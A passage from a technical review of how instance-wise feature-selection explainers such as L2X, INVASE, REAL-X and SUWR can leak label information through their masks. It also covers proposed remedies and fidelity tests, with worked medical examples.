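2. For a new instance, it finds the 400 training rows that the foundation model represents most similarly.
3. It fits a second linear formula to the errors that the first one makes on those rows.
4. It adds the two formulas and uses the result to make the prediction.

The weights have to work for up to 400 rows at once, which leaves much less room for arbitrary choices than if they only had to match a single number. On ten data sets, the second formula raised accuracy from 76.1% to 89.9%. The feature contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the score for each class, but not to the final probability, because the method then clips and rescales the scores.

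Even here, a weight of zero doesn't mean that the feature had no effect. The foundation model uses every feature to find similar rows, so a feature can change the formula without appearing in it. A faster variant of TICL³ blends formulas that it has fitted in advance. In tests on real data, every weight for the predicted class was zero for 43.8% of instances. The predictions for those instances still varied, because the features affected which formulas the method blended and therefore the intercept.

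### What built-in selection guarantees

In a model that hides features, a selector produces a mask m(x) for each instance x. The prediction is f(m(x) ⊙ x), where f is the predictor and ⊙ means multiplying each feature by its mask entry. If the entry is 0, the predictor receives 0 whatever the feature's real value is, so changing that value can't change the prediction as long as the mask stays the same. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this "certification of exclusion". A post-hoc explanation can't provide this guarantee, because the model it explains received every feature.

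The guarantee holds only if a feature's mask entry is exactly zero, and in TabNet the entry must be zero at every step. The model must also apply the mask before any layer mixes the features. If a text model mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's representation before it hides some words, the representations of the remaining words still carry information about the hidden ones.

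Even when these conditions hold, the mask can change, because the selector reads every feature and may select different ones if a hidden value changes. Suppose a chest-pain model selects only the heart scan for patients with abnormal troponin and only the X-ray for everyone else. For one patient with abnormal troponin, the model predicts a 30% risk from the heart scan. If that patient's troponin had been normal, the selector would have chosen the X-ray, and the predicted risk might have been 4%. Troponin would then change the prediction by 26 percentage points without appearing in either explanation.

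The rationale design ensures only that the predictor receives no words other than the selected ones, although *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes it as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. In an example that Liu and colleagues chose for effect, the selector picks a single full stop from a positive beer review. The guarantee holds, but the explanation is useless. If the selector picks full stops mostly from positive reviews, the predictor can learn that a full stop means a positive review.

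They also trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review without trying to help the prediction. A new predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments seem to have contained little real evidence. The predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, and it may have reached 95% largely by memorizing the training fragments.

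Global selection avoids the problem because its mask is the same for every patient and so contains no information about any one of them. Changing a dropped feature can't affect the prediction, so the hospital doesn't need to measure that feature. With conditional stochastic gates, the mask can contain information only about the context variables. LSPIN, TabNet and INVASE have no such limit, because their masks can depend on anything in the patient's record.

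## Can a selection of features mislead about how the prediction was made?

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to select one of the 784 pixels in each MNIST image and recognise the handwritten digit from that pixel alone. The predictor named the right digit for 96.0% of the test images. A single pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. When they gave the same pixels to a network that had learned to predict from random sets of pixels, it got 11.4% right, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits.

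L2X's selections can mislead because its selector reads the whole image and can identify the digit on its own. The selector then picks a pixel in one place for a 3 and another for a 7, and the predictor learns which place goes with which digit. Someone who took the highlighted pixel as an explanation would think the model had recognised the digit from that pixel, when it had used the whole image.

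The researchers tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels and, as in their other image experiments, kept the smallest limit that gave accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% achieved with full images. A hospital that wants short explanations and accurate predictions could easily follow the same rule and end up with selections that encode the prediction instead of explaining it.

The problem also occurs in medical images. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X classified 75% correctly from a few selected patches. The network trained on random patches got only 54% right from the same selections. Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, also found that L2X can encode a model's outputs in its masks, and that this depends on mask size.

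### Why training rewards a code

Jethani and colleagues prove two lemmas about methods that train the selector and predictor together. For the lemma that covers the digit result, they assume that the features fully determine the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that each extra selected feature adds to a penalty. Under these assumptions, the total loss is lowest when the selector picks at most one feature per instance.

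The proof assigns each class its own feature. The selector determines the class and selects that class's feature, and the predictor then identifies the class from which feature was selected. The predictions are perfect, so selecting a second feature would only increase the penalty. L2X has no penalty, but setting k, the number of features it selects, to a small value has the same effect.

If the label is partly random, the selector has to pass on a set of probabilities instead of a class, which takes more masks. An image with 784 pixels has 307,721 masks of at most two pixels, and each can stand for a different set of probabilities. Even the eleven features of the Syn data sets allow 232 masks of at most three features. That many masks are enough to give a patient's risk to within half a percentage point without the predictor using the value of any feature.

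The other lemma is about switch features. The earlier chest-pain model selects only the heart scan or only the X-ray depending on whether troponin was abnormal, so the selection already gives the predictor that information. Adding troponin to the selected features wouldn't improve the predictions, so the penalty favours leaving it out.

The general proof makes the same comparison for any rule that branches like a tree and uses a different set of features at the end of each branch. These sets can overlap. For example, one branch might use X1 to X8 and the other X4 to X10, and the predictor could still distinguish them. At the lowest loss, the selector never picks a feature that is used only to determine which branch applies.

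The earlier Syn4 instance, with X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and X11 = −0.5, shows how much leakage can lower the loss. With a penalty of 0.1 per feature, the total loss was 0.665 for selecting X1, X2 and X11, and 0.694 for selecting only X1 and X2. But if the predictor has learned that only X1 and X2 are selected when X11 is negative, it predicts as well with those two features as with all three. The total loss for the pair then falls to 0.565, so leaving out X11 becomes the better choice.

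Normal accuracy tests don't reveal whether a selection is misleading. On Syn4, INVASE selected the switch for only 41% of instances, but its predictor had an AUROC of 0.803. REAL-X, a method that Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent leakage, selected the switch every time and had an AUROC of 0.782. Someone who compared only the AUROCs would choose INVASE.

The lemmas describe the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. On the digits, INVASE selected much the same pixels in every image instead of finding a one-pixel code. Its selections were still unreliable as explanations, since its own predictor got 93.1% right from them, while the network trained on random pixels got 50.3%.

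### A definition of leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Let S be the selected features, x_S their values and x_H the values of the hidden features. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S),

and no feature leakage if

p(x_H | x_S) = p(x_H | x_S, the selector chose S).

Both equations must hold for every selection that can occur. They mean that once we know the selected values, learning that the selector chose those features gives us no further information about the label or the hidden values.

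Bayes' rule turns these definitions into a condition on the selector. For the label, it gives

p(y | x_S, S chosen) = p(y | x_S) × p(S chosen | x_S, y) / p(S chosen | x_S).

The fraction has to equal 1, so once we know x_S, the probability of choosing S must not depend on the label. By the same argument, it must not depend on the hidden values either. Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that a selector has no leakage if and only if its probability of choosing S depends on nothing except the values of the features in S.

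We can test the chest-pain lists against this condition. Suppose the selector picks troponin and the heart scan whenever troponin is abnormal. Any two patients with the same values for both features then get the same list, so there is no leakage. If the selector instead picks only the scan when troponin is abnormal, two patients with the same scan result can get different lists because their troponin levels differ. The list then leaks information about troponin, which the selector left out.

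INVASE's selector reads the features but never the label, so it can leak information about the label only by leaking hidden features. Preventing feature leakage therefore also prevents label leakage. The reverse isn't true, because a selection might reveal a hidden feature unrelated to the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues still count this as leakage, since a reader would assume that the selection excludes the hidden values.

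They illustrate both kinds with two fair coins, x1 and x2, each worth 0 or 1. The label is the total, y = x1 + x2. Normally a predictor would need both coins to get every total right, but this selector makes do with fewer:

| x1 | x2 | Predictor receives | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor receives a different input in each row, so it can learn the correct total for each. It could even reconstruct both coins, although the selector hides five of the eight values in the table, or 62.5%. Without leakage, a predictor that received x1 = 1 would have to treat totals of 1 and 2 as equally likely. The selector fails the condition because it selects x1 alone in the first row but not in the third, although x1 is 1 in both.

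### Results that are impossible without leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues used their condition to test existing methods. They made a data set with ten features, each 0 or 1, in which all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. The label is

y = (x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x5·x6 + x7·x8 + x9·x10)².

Because they knew the whole distribution, they could calculate, for any average number of selected features, the lowest prediction error a selector can reach without leakage. They used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. A selector with a lower error at the same number of features must be leaking.

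L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all did better than this limit. TabNet predicted every label correctly from two features. Without leakage, perfect prediction takes at least 7.5 features on average, because it requires the values of all five products. If the first feature in a pair is 0, the product is 0 and the second doesn't matter, but if the first is 1, the second is needed too. This averages 1.5 features per pair.

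The REAL-X result is surprising because its predictor trains on randomly chosen masks and can't learn a code from the selector. But a selector can leak information even if the predictor has learned no code. In the two-coin example, suppose the predictor has learned the average total for every possible selection, so it predicts 1 when it receives no values. The selector can hide both coins whenever they differ, since the total is then 1, and show both whenever they match. All four predictions are right, with half of the values hidden. The predictor has used each selection correctly, but the selector has used the hidden values to decide when a prediction of 1 would be right. REAL-X probably beat the limit in a similar way.

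This also explains why two papers seem to disagree about REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues list it among the methods that avoid leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues say that it leaks. Ellinson and colleagues are concerned with predictors that learn to use the mask itself as information, which REAL-X prevents. Oosterhuis and colleagues also count it as leakage when a selector chooses features based on the values of the features it hides.

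The experiment made leakage as easy as possible by training and testing the methods on the same 1,024 instances. A memorised code works perfectly on those instances but may fail on new patients. The results therefore show that all four methods can leak, but not how much they leak on ordinary data.

### How often do trained models miss the switch?

Ellinson and colleagues show that a selector can leave out a switch feature even when every branch uses the same other features. In their example, a café's profit depends on different drinks below 20°C than on warmer days. The selector hides the temperature on all warm days by replacing it with zero. The predictor learns to treat exactly zero as "warm", so the predictions stay the same with one feature fewer. This also works if the switch affects the label directly, as when a shop sells ice cream only on days of 25°C or more.

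The selector can use this trick on whichever side of the threshold is more common. Ellinson and colleagues conclude that leakage can make a method miss a switch at least as often as the more common side occurs. In Syn4 to Syn6, X11 is negative half the time, so a method can miss it 50% of the time. Over 20 runs, INVASE selected X11 at a median rate of about 51%, and L2X at about 58%.

The match with 50% is weaker evidence than it looks. Ellinson and colleagues point out that their result shows only that such a solution exists. Training may fail to find it, or may find another that misses the switch more often. The lemma of Jethani and colleagues implies a miss rate of 100% at the lowest loss on these data sets. In experiments by Jethani and colleagues, L2X selected the switch for 24% to 62% of instances and INVASE for 38% to 47%. When Ellinson and colleagues introduced correlations between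 the features, INVASE selected the switch 6% of the time on average with a correlation of 0.1 and 72% with a correlation of 0.2, in single runs on each data set.

The rest of INVASE's selections provide better evidence. When Ellinson and colleagues added X11 wherever INVASE had missed it, the true positive rate rose to at least 99.8% on all three data sets. This means INVASE had found nearly every other relevant feature, so it hadn't simply failed to learn the task. Yoon's earlier result on Syn5, where INVASE almost never selected X11, the switch, when it was negative, also looks just like the café trick.

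Poor training, rather than leakage, could plausibly explain why L2X missed the switch. L2X selected five of the eleven features, and five features chosen at random would include the switch 45% of the time. On Syn4, it found 44% of the relevant features and 65% of its selections were irrelevant, about what random selection would give.

Post-hoc methods can also miss the switch feature, X11. With independent features, SHAP put X11 among its top features for 81% of instances and LIME for only 18%, although neither trains a predictor that could learn a code. Finding the switch doesn't rule out leakage either. In the experiments of Oosterhuis and colleagues, TabNet selected it for about 99% of instances on Syn4 and Syn5, but TabNet was also the method that needed only two features for the ten-feature problem.

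### SHAP scores for a chosen class

SHAP has no selector, but a list of its highest-scoring features can still mislead, because the user has to choose which class to explain. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that the list can make the chosen class look more likely than it is. The paper calls methods with this problem class-dependent, and counts LIME, FastSHAP and several gradient-based methods among them.

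The simplest case is an explanation of the true label. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 0.25 + x1/2, where x1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A patient with x1 = 0.2 has a risk of 35%, compared with an average of 50%. If the patient died, x1 gets a score of −0.15, so a list of features that support the outcome leaves it out, and the risk appears to be 50%. If the patient survived, x1 gets a score of +0.15 and appears on the list, which gives the correct 65% chance of survival. In both cases, the list makes the outcome look at least as likely as the full record does.

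A list that depends only on the features can't, on average, contain more information about the label than the features themselves. So if a network predicts the true label better from the listed features than from all of them, the list may be leaking information about the label.

Jethani and colleagues tried this on heart recordings (ECGs), images of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. They gave a growing share of the features, highest-scoring first, to a network trained on randomly masked inputs. When features were scored for the true label, many of the seven class-dependent methods picked subsets that gave better predictions than the full set of features, on all three data sets.

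The network might simply have predicted better from fewer features. To check this, the researchers used two new methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which don't receive the label and therefore can't leak it in this way. Any improvement these methods show over the full input has to come from errors in the network. They improved slightly on two of the data sets, but by less than the class-dependent methods did, so most of the class-dependent methods' improvement seems to have come from leakage.

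A doctor with a new patient doesn't know the true label, so they would normally explain the class the model predicts. This prevents the leak on average, but individual explanations can still be overconfident. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a model gives a patient a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The discharge summary contains the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

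In another of their examples, a model chooses between diagnoses A, B and C using two independent features. x1 is 1 for 80% of patients and 0 for the rest, while x2 is 1 for half of all patients and 0 for the other half. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the model gives A a probability of 100%. Otherwise it gives A 50%, and B and C 25% each. The model therefore always predicts A, with an average probability of 70%.

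For a patient whose features are both 0, the model gives A a probability of 50%. Knowing only x1 = 0 also gives 50%, but knowing only x2 = 0 gives 90%, because most patients have x1 = 1. The SHAP scores for A are −0.3 for x1 and +0.1 for x2. A list with only the highest-scoring feature would show x2 = 0, which suggests that the model gives A a probability of 90% instead of 50%.

The error depends on how the user ranks the scores. Jethani and colleagues put the most positive scores first. Someone who ranked them by absolute value would list x1 first here and get the correct 50%. Showing all the scores would also help, since the −0.3 is a clear warning.

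### Scoring the whole distribution

SHAP-KL keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S), the value of a subset. Instead of the probability of one class, it uses

v(S) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) ).

A feature's score now measures how much closer it brings the probabilities of all the classes to those the model gives with the full input. For the patient above, x1 gets +0.30 and x2 gets −0.21. The list shows x1 = 0, which gives the correct probability of 50% for A. FastSHAP-KL is the amortised version.

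The next table compares each method with its class-dependent version when the class to explain is the predicted class. SHAP-S is a version of SHAP with conditional fill-in. The figures are log-probabilities of the true label, averaged over lists of different lengths, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
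| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |

The new scores were better on the ECGs. On the retinal images, only the fast version was clearly better, and on the discharge summaries both were slightly worse. SHAP-KL also scored much better than SHAP-S on photographs from CIFAR-10 (−1.008 against −1.461). Jethani and colleagues prove that the best ranking by this measure must depend on the whole distribution, but SHAP-KL doesn't optimize the measure directly. They conclude that it isn't clear which kind of method to prefer for predicted classes.

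Scores for a single class are still useful when the same class is explained for every instance. A chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing has no reason to consider the other outcome separately. Someone using class-dependent scores for a diagnosis should look at the explanations for all the classes, though Jethani and colleagues doubt this is realistic.

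SHAP-KL doesn't meet the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues either. In the example with three diagnoses, a patient with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 gets a one-feature list that shows x2 = 0, while a patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 gets one that shows x1 = 0. Anyone who knows how SHAP-KL works can therefore infer from a list with only x2 = 0 that x1 is 1 and diagnosis A is certain, although x2 = 0 by itself implies only a 90% probability of A.

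## What stops leakage, and what does each remedy cost?

A selection can leak information because the predictor has learned what each mask means, or because the selector uses hidden values to choose what to hide. Researchers have proposed at least five remedies. REAL-X and ProtoGate limit what the predictor can learn. LEX and Hide&Seek replace hidden features with realistic values, so that the predictor can't easily detect which ones are hidden. SUWR limits what information the selector can use, and it is the only one of the five with a proof that rules out both kinds of leakage.

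### REAL-X: a predictor trained on random masks

The predictors in L2X and INVASE can learn a code because they train only on masks that the selector has chosen. REAL-X instead trains its predictor on random masks, which keep each feature with 50% probability whatever the instance. These masks contain no information about the label, so there is no code to learn, and the predictor does best by estimating p(y | x_S) for every subset S. The selector is then trained to choose the mask that minimizes this predictor's loss plus a penalty of λ for each selected feature, as in INVASE.

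The REAL-X algorithm that Jethani and colleagues published trains the predictor and selector in the same loop. Each update of the predictor uses random masks, and each update of the selector uses the selector's own masks. They found that finishing the predictor before starting on the selector worked about as well.

With this kind of predictor, leaving out a switch feature makes the predictions worse. For the earlier Syn4 instance, adding X11 to X1 and X2 lowers the average loss from 0.494 to 0.365, so the selector should include X11 whenever λ is below 0.129.

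Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X to check that the random masks made the difference. It uses the same penalty and gradient estimation method as REAL-X but trains the predictor on the selector's masks. They then gave each method's selections to a separate network trained on random masks. On handwritten digits, this network got 86.7% right from the pixels REAL-X selected and 56.9% from those BASE-X selected. On the chest X-rays, the figures were 70.3% and 51.7%. The test somewhat favours REAL-X, because its predictor is also trained on random masks.

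As a more independent check, two radiologists looked at 50 random X-rays from the test set, each with the patches that four methods had selected, in random order. They ranked the methods by whether the patches gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, with ties allowed.

| Method | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

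REAL-X ranked first, or tied for first, almost every time. Its patches tended to lie along the edges of the heart, where a radiologist would look. But the radiologists judged whether a person could make the diagnosis from these patches, not whether the network had done so. L2X could show only ten patches, while the other methods could vary the number, which may partly explain its low rank.

The main drawback of REAL-X is that its predictor must learn to predict from every possible subset of features. Eleven features give 2,048 masks, and each one comes up about five times in a pass through 10,000 training instances. Random masks for a 784-pixel digit image nearly always keep between 350 and 434 pixels, so the predictor is almost never trained on the short selections that people want from an explanation. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X's predictions quickly got worse as they raised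 λ, and suggest this mismatch as the reason. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE on the data sets with a switch, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to the random masks.

A keep probability below 50% would train the predictor on more short selections and fewer long ones. Someone who already knows roughly how many features the explanations will contain could probably reduce the problem this way.

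### Why REAL-X can leak without a code

REAL-X reliably finds the switch, but Oosterhuis and colleagues showed that it still leaks. In the earlier two-coin example, where y = x1 + x2, a selector can make every predicted total correct by hiding both coins when they differ and showing both when they match, even if the predictor has learned no code.

REAL-X's training objective can favour this selector. Suppose the predictor gives the correct probabilities for whatever input it receives, without taking into account how the selector chose the mask. If it receives nothing, it assigns probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% to the totals 0, 1 and 2.

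The table gives the predictor's loss plus the penalty when λ = 0.5. It is a constructed illustration, not a result from an experiment.

| Coins | Show neither | Show one | Show both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ (y = 1) | 0.693 | 1.193 | 1.000 |
| Match (y = 0 or 2) | 1.386 | 1.193 | 1.000 |

The selector gets the lowest average loss, 0.847, by showing neither coin when they differ and both when they match. Without leakage, the lowest it can get is 1.000, by always showing both. The leaking selector is still the best for any λ between about 0.35 and 0.69.

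Someone who saw an empty explanation would think the model predicts 1 whatever the coins are, when it actually got an empty input because the coins differ. A hospital model could likewise show no features for patients whose risk is close to the average, and nobody reading the explanation would know that the selector had first used the whole record.

### ProtoGate: prediction from the nearest neighbours

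ProtoGate uses a predictor with no weights to train. Jiang and colleagues designed ProtoGate for biomedical tables with thousands of features and few patients. Its selector produces gates between 0 and 1, much as LSPIN does. An extra penalty on the selector's first layer encourages the selector to rely on the same features for everyone, though it can still select others for individual patients.

To make a prediction, ProtoGate:

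1. Applies the selector to every training patient and stores the masked records with their labels.
2. Applies the selector to the new patient.
3. Finds the K stored records that are closest to the new patient's masked record.
4. Predicts the most common label among them.

Training adjusts the selector so that more of each patient's K nearest neighbours share the patient's label. Ordinary sorting has no useful gradient, so ProtoGate trains with a smooth approximation of it. After training, it switches to a standard algorithm, which cuts prediction time by almost half.

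Jiang and colleagues argue that this eliminates co-adaptation, in which a selector and predictor learn to work together on poor features, because the predictor can't learn anything. That claim is too strong, because the selector also masks the stored records. Suppose two genes are unrelated to cancer and have values between 4 and 6 in every patient. The selector uses other genes to identify the patients with cancer, then keeps only gene 1 for them and only gene 2 for the rest. The masked records look like (5, 0) for patients with cancer and (0, 5) for those without. Two records from the same group are at most 2 apart, while records from different groups are at least 5.6 apart. The nearest neighbours therefore always have the right label, even though the selected genes are unrelated to cancer.

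The training objective only measures whether neighbours have the same label, so it would favour this solution. The nearest-neighbour rule does rule out some codes, because a code only works if it brings patients with the same label close together. The pressure to use the same features for everyone probably also helps, since a selector that keeps the same genes for all patients can't send a code.

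To look for leakage, Jiang and colleagues ranked methods by accuracy and by how well they found the right features, using three artificial data sets, each with 200 instances and 100 features. ProtoGate never ranked higher for accuracy than for features, while LSPIN ranked first for accuracy on one data set but sixth out of ten for features. This is encouraging for ProtoGate, but ranks only compare the methods with one another, so a small leak could easily go unnoticed.

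ProtoGate works well only if patients with similar selected features tend to have the same label. A hospital would also have to keep the masked training records for as long as it used the model, and compare each new patient with all of them. But doctors can see which earlier patients a prediction is based on. In an example with colon samples, ProtoGate identifies the three most similar ones.

### LEX: realistic values for hidden features

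L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all replace hidden features with zero. In LEX, Senetaire and colleagues replace them with random draws instead, ideally from the values that such features take in instances that match the selected ones. The prediction is the average over these draws:

p(y | x_S) ≈ average of f(x_S, x̂_H), with x̂_H drawn from p(x_H | x_S).

Here f is the predictor, x_H the hidden features, and x̂_H their fill-in values. Senetaire and colleagues call this multiple imputation, although in training they sampled ten masks per instance and drew only one set of fill-in values for each mask.

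A fixed fill-in value makes it easy to see which features are hidden. If a blood test result is exactly 0.000, for example, the selector has almost certainly hidden it. A realistic random value doesn't reveal that a feature is hidden.

They tested the idea on pairs of images, a handwritten digit and an item of clothing, placed side by side in random order. In one version, the label is the digit, so any pixel a method selects from the clothing is a mistake. About 19% of the pixels in a digit image are lit, which is roughly 10% of the pair, so they focused on selections of about that size.

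At that size, LEX selected fewer clothing pixels with random draws than with zero fill-in or REAL-X's combination of zeros and random training masks. It also selected fewer than SHAP, LIME and FastSHAP did when explaining a separate classifier. Its accuracy was still close to that classifier's 97%.

The test can detect only some kinds of leakage. It catches a selector that picks pixels from the clothing, but a selector could also send a code using only pixels from the digit, as L2X did on ordinary digit images, and the test would score that selection as perfect.

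Senetaire and colleagues also tested fill-in constants from −10 to 9 on Syn6, selecting five of the eleven features. Both the accuracy and the quality of the selections fell sharply when the constant was below −1 or above 1. The result was similar whether or not the predictor had trained on random masks.

Choosing a constant to replace hidden features involves a trade-off. Jethani and colleagues recommend a value that the feature can never take, so that the predictor can distinguish a hidden feature from a real one. Senetaire and colleagues found that such values work badly in practice, probably because they are so far from the rest of the data that they disrupt training. But a constant within the feature's normal range can be ambiguous. For example, the background of a digit image is already zero, so replacing a background pixel with zero leaves the image unchanged.

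Random draws avoid this choice but need a model of the data to draw from. For the image pairs, Senetaire and colleagues fitted a mixture of simple distributions to the pixels. For detecting smiles in photographs of faces, they used a large generative network and, separately, values from other photographs chosen at random. Neither did noticeably better than a constant in accuracy or in selecting pixels around the mouth, so the benefit seems to depend on the data. Predictions can also change from one draw to the next unless the developers average over enough draws.

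### Hide&Seek: features blended with random draws

Hide&Seek also uses random draws, but it doesn't have to hide a feature completely. For each feature, the predictor receives

z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂,

where x is the real value, m is the mask entry between 0 and 1, and x̂ is the value of the same feature in a random training instance.

Syn4 illustrates how random draws discourage leakage. In this dataset, the sign of X11 determines which formula applies. If hidden features are replaced with zeros, a selector can hide X11 whenever it is negative, and the predictor learns to treat zero as negative. If a random draw replaces X11 instead, the predictor can no longer rely on this signal. Out of 10,000 instances, about 5,000 have a negative X11, and about 2,500 of these get a positive value in its place. The predictor can't distinguish these from the 5,000 instances where X11 is positive, so it applies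 the wrong formula to about a quarter of all instances. Hiding X11 now makes the predictions worse, so training favors keeping it.

The penalty on selected features starts near zero and grows during training:

λₜ = (t / T)² × λ_max,

where t is the current pass through the data and T is the total number of passes. Ellinson and colleagues used 500 passes and a maximum of 0.3, so the penalty is 0.012 after 100 passes and 0.075 after 250. On the Syn data sets, Hide&Seek found 98% of the relevant features on average with this schedule, but only 78% when the penalty grew in a straight line. Higher powers than 2 found slightly more, at the cost of more irrelevant ones.

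Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if every mask entry is 0 or 1 and the hidden features are drawn from the conditional distribution, p(x_H | x_S). The predictor would then receive inputs that look like real instances, with no sign that anything was hidden.

In practice, Hide&Seek draws each replacement value separately from that feature's marginal distribution, which ignores how the features depend on one another. This is much easier but weakens the argument. If blood markers A and B always match in real patients, a random value for B will often fail to match A. A predictor that has learned how the two are related can detect that one was replaced, so the selector can still encode information in its choice of features. Ellinson and colleagues expect this code to be much harder to learn than one in which zeros mark the hidden features.

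Their experiments support this for switch features. They raised the correlation between every pair of features in steps from 0 to 0.9, and Hide&Seek selected the switch for at least 99.4% of instances at every step. They also tried knockoffs, artificial copies that preserve more of the links between features, but these did no better than marginal draws. They did not test Hide&Seek on the ten-feature problem of Oosterhuis and colleagues, where they could have used a known limit to detect other kinds of leakage.

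Leakage is possible even with exact conditional draws, because the argument assumes that the selected set is fixed, while the selector chooses it after seeing the data. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for knockoffs, but it affects conditional draws too. Suppose again that a selector hides both coins when they differ and shows them when they match. The coins are independent, so marginal and conditional draws are the same. Half of the time the coins match, and the predictor receives their real values. The rest of the time it receives two random values, which differ in half of those cases. The predictor therefore receives two different values only when the coins are hidden, which means the total is 1.

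However, the gain from this leak is small. With a penalty of 0.5 per coin, the leaking selector's total loss is 0.977, compared with 1.000 for always showing both coins. The same selector reached 0.847 with REAL-X's honest predictor. Random draws therefore make this leak much less worthwhile but don't rule it out.

Blending also means that features missing from the explanation can affect the prediction. Hide&Seek lists a feature as selected if its mask entry is above 0.5. A feature with an entry of 0.3 isn't listed, but the predictor still receives 30% of its value mixed with noise. The penalty pushes such entries towards zero, but they may not reach it.

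### SUWR: features revealed one step at a time

The other four remedies all allow the selector to read the whole instance. Oosterhuis and colleagues designed SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion", so that the selector never sees a feature before selecting it. It works as follows:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Give the selector the values revealed so far. It outputs a probability of stopping, and a random draw decides whether to stop.
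3. If the process continues, the selector uses the same revealed values to set a probability for each remaining feature, and a random draw picks the next one to reveal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process stops or reaches a maximum number of steps. The predictor then makes its prediction from the revealed values.

SUWR never hides a feature again after revealing it. Otherwise the selector could use troponin to choose the next test and then remove troponin from the list.

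For the chest-pain patients, SUWR might reveal troponin first, then the heart scan if troponin is abnormal or the X-ray if it is normal. The probability of ending up with troponin and the scan, in that order, is the product of the probabilities of:

- not stopping at the start and choosing troponin, which are the same for every patient
- not stopping and choosing the scan, given the troponin value
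- stopping, given the troponin and scan values.

None of these depends on the X-ray or on anything else that stays hidden. If the same two features could also be selected in the other order, we add the probability of that order, which also depends only on their two values. The total therefore depends only on those values, which is the condition for a selector without leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that SUWR meets this condition whatever networks it uses and however the developers train them.

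SUWR also solves the earlier problem, where a hidden troponin value changes a prediction by changing which test the selector picks. With SUWR, troponin can influence the choice only if it has already been selected. Because the model never needs the hidden values, a hospital could order the tests one at a time and skip the rest.

### Why the first choice is blind

At the start, SUWR's selector has no values to work with, so it must use the same probabilities for every patient. Any selector without leakage has this weakness if it picks exactly one feature per patient. Suppose it picks either the heart scan or the X-ray. The probability of picking the scan can depend only on the scan result, and the probability of picking the X-ray only on the X-ray result. The two probabilities must add up to 1. If only the scan result changes, the probability of picking the X-ray stays the same, so the probability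 of picking the scan must stay the same too. This means neither probability can depend on either result.

The argument works for any number of features, as long as every combination of values can occur. But if markers A and B always match, a selector can show only A when both are high and only B when both are low. This selector doesn't leak, because each marker's value already reveals the other's. SUWR can't reproduce it, because SUWR's first choice would have to depend on the markers' values. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that SUWR can reproduce every leakage-free selector when all combinations are possible.

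Preventing leakage reduces accuracy in the two-coin example. The average squared error of the predicted total is 0.5 with no coins shown, 0.25 with one and 0 with both. A selector without leakage that shows one coin on average can't get below 0.25. The leaking selector had no error, but its extra accuracy came from the hidden values.

The blind choice does little harm when one feature is useful for every input. On the data sets with a switch, SUWR consistently learned to reveal the switch first. It also works reasonably well on clothing images, because the items are all centred in the same way. SUWR recognised a pair of trousers from two small patches and a bag from four, one of which was empty. Users can follow how the prediction changes with each patch. In one example, the model identified a sandal after three patches but revealed more to increase its confidence.

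Text is likely to be much harder. In a 200-word review, SUWR would have to choose which position to reveal first without reading any of the review, so it would often reveal a word like "the", which it couldn't later remove from the explanation. A selector that reads the whole review can pick "delicious" first, but its choice then depends on words that it hides.

SUWR also takes more computation, because it runs the selector again at every step. For the clothing images, Oosterhuis and colleagues revealed nine pixels at a time, which reduces the number of steps but makes the explanation coarser. They suggest small, fast selectors for data with many features. Lyu (2025) writes in *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval* that the approach also applies to the models search engines use to rank documents.

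## How is fidelity tested, and which tests can be fooled?

A model can predict well even when the features it selects don't show how it reached its answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Real data also come without a list of the correct features. Most tests therefore hide some features and measure how the prediction changes. They differ in which features they hide and which model makes the prediction, and any of them can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

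### Tests on the original model

The post-hoc accuracy that Chen and colleagues used for L2X measures only how often the original model's answer stays the same. Two related measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, use how far the model's score for that answer falls. Sufficiency is the fall when the model receives only the selected features, so smaller is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are removed, so larger is better.

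The two can disagree. Suppose a hospital model starts from a 10% risk of death, adds 60 percentage points if blood marker P, Q or both are high, and adds another 20 if marker R is high. The model treats a hidden marker as low. A patient with all three markers high has a 90% risk.

| Explanation | Risk with only this marker | Risk without this marker |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 90% |
| R | 30% | 70% |

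P is the better explanation by sufficiency because it comes closer to 90% on its own, but R is better by comprehensiveness because removing P changes nothing while Q stays high.

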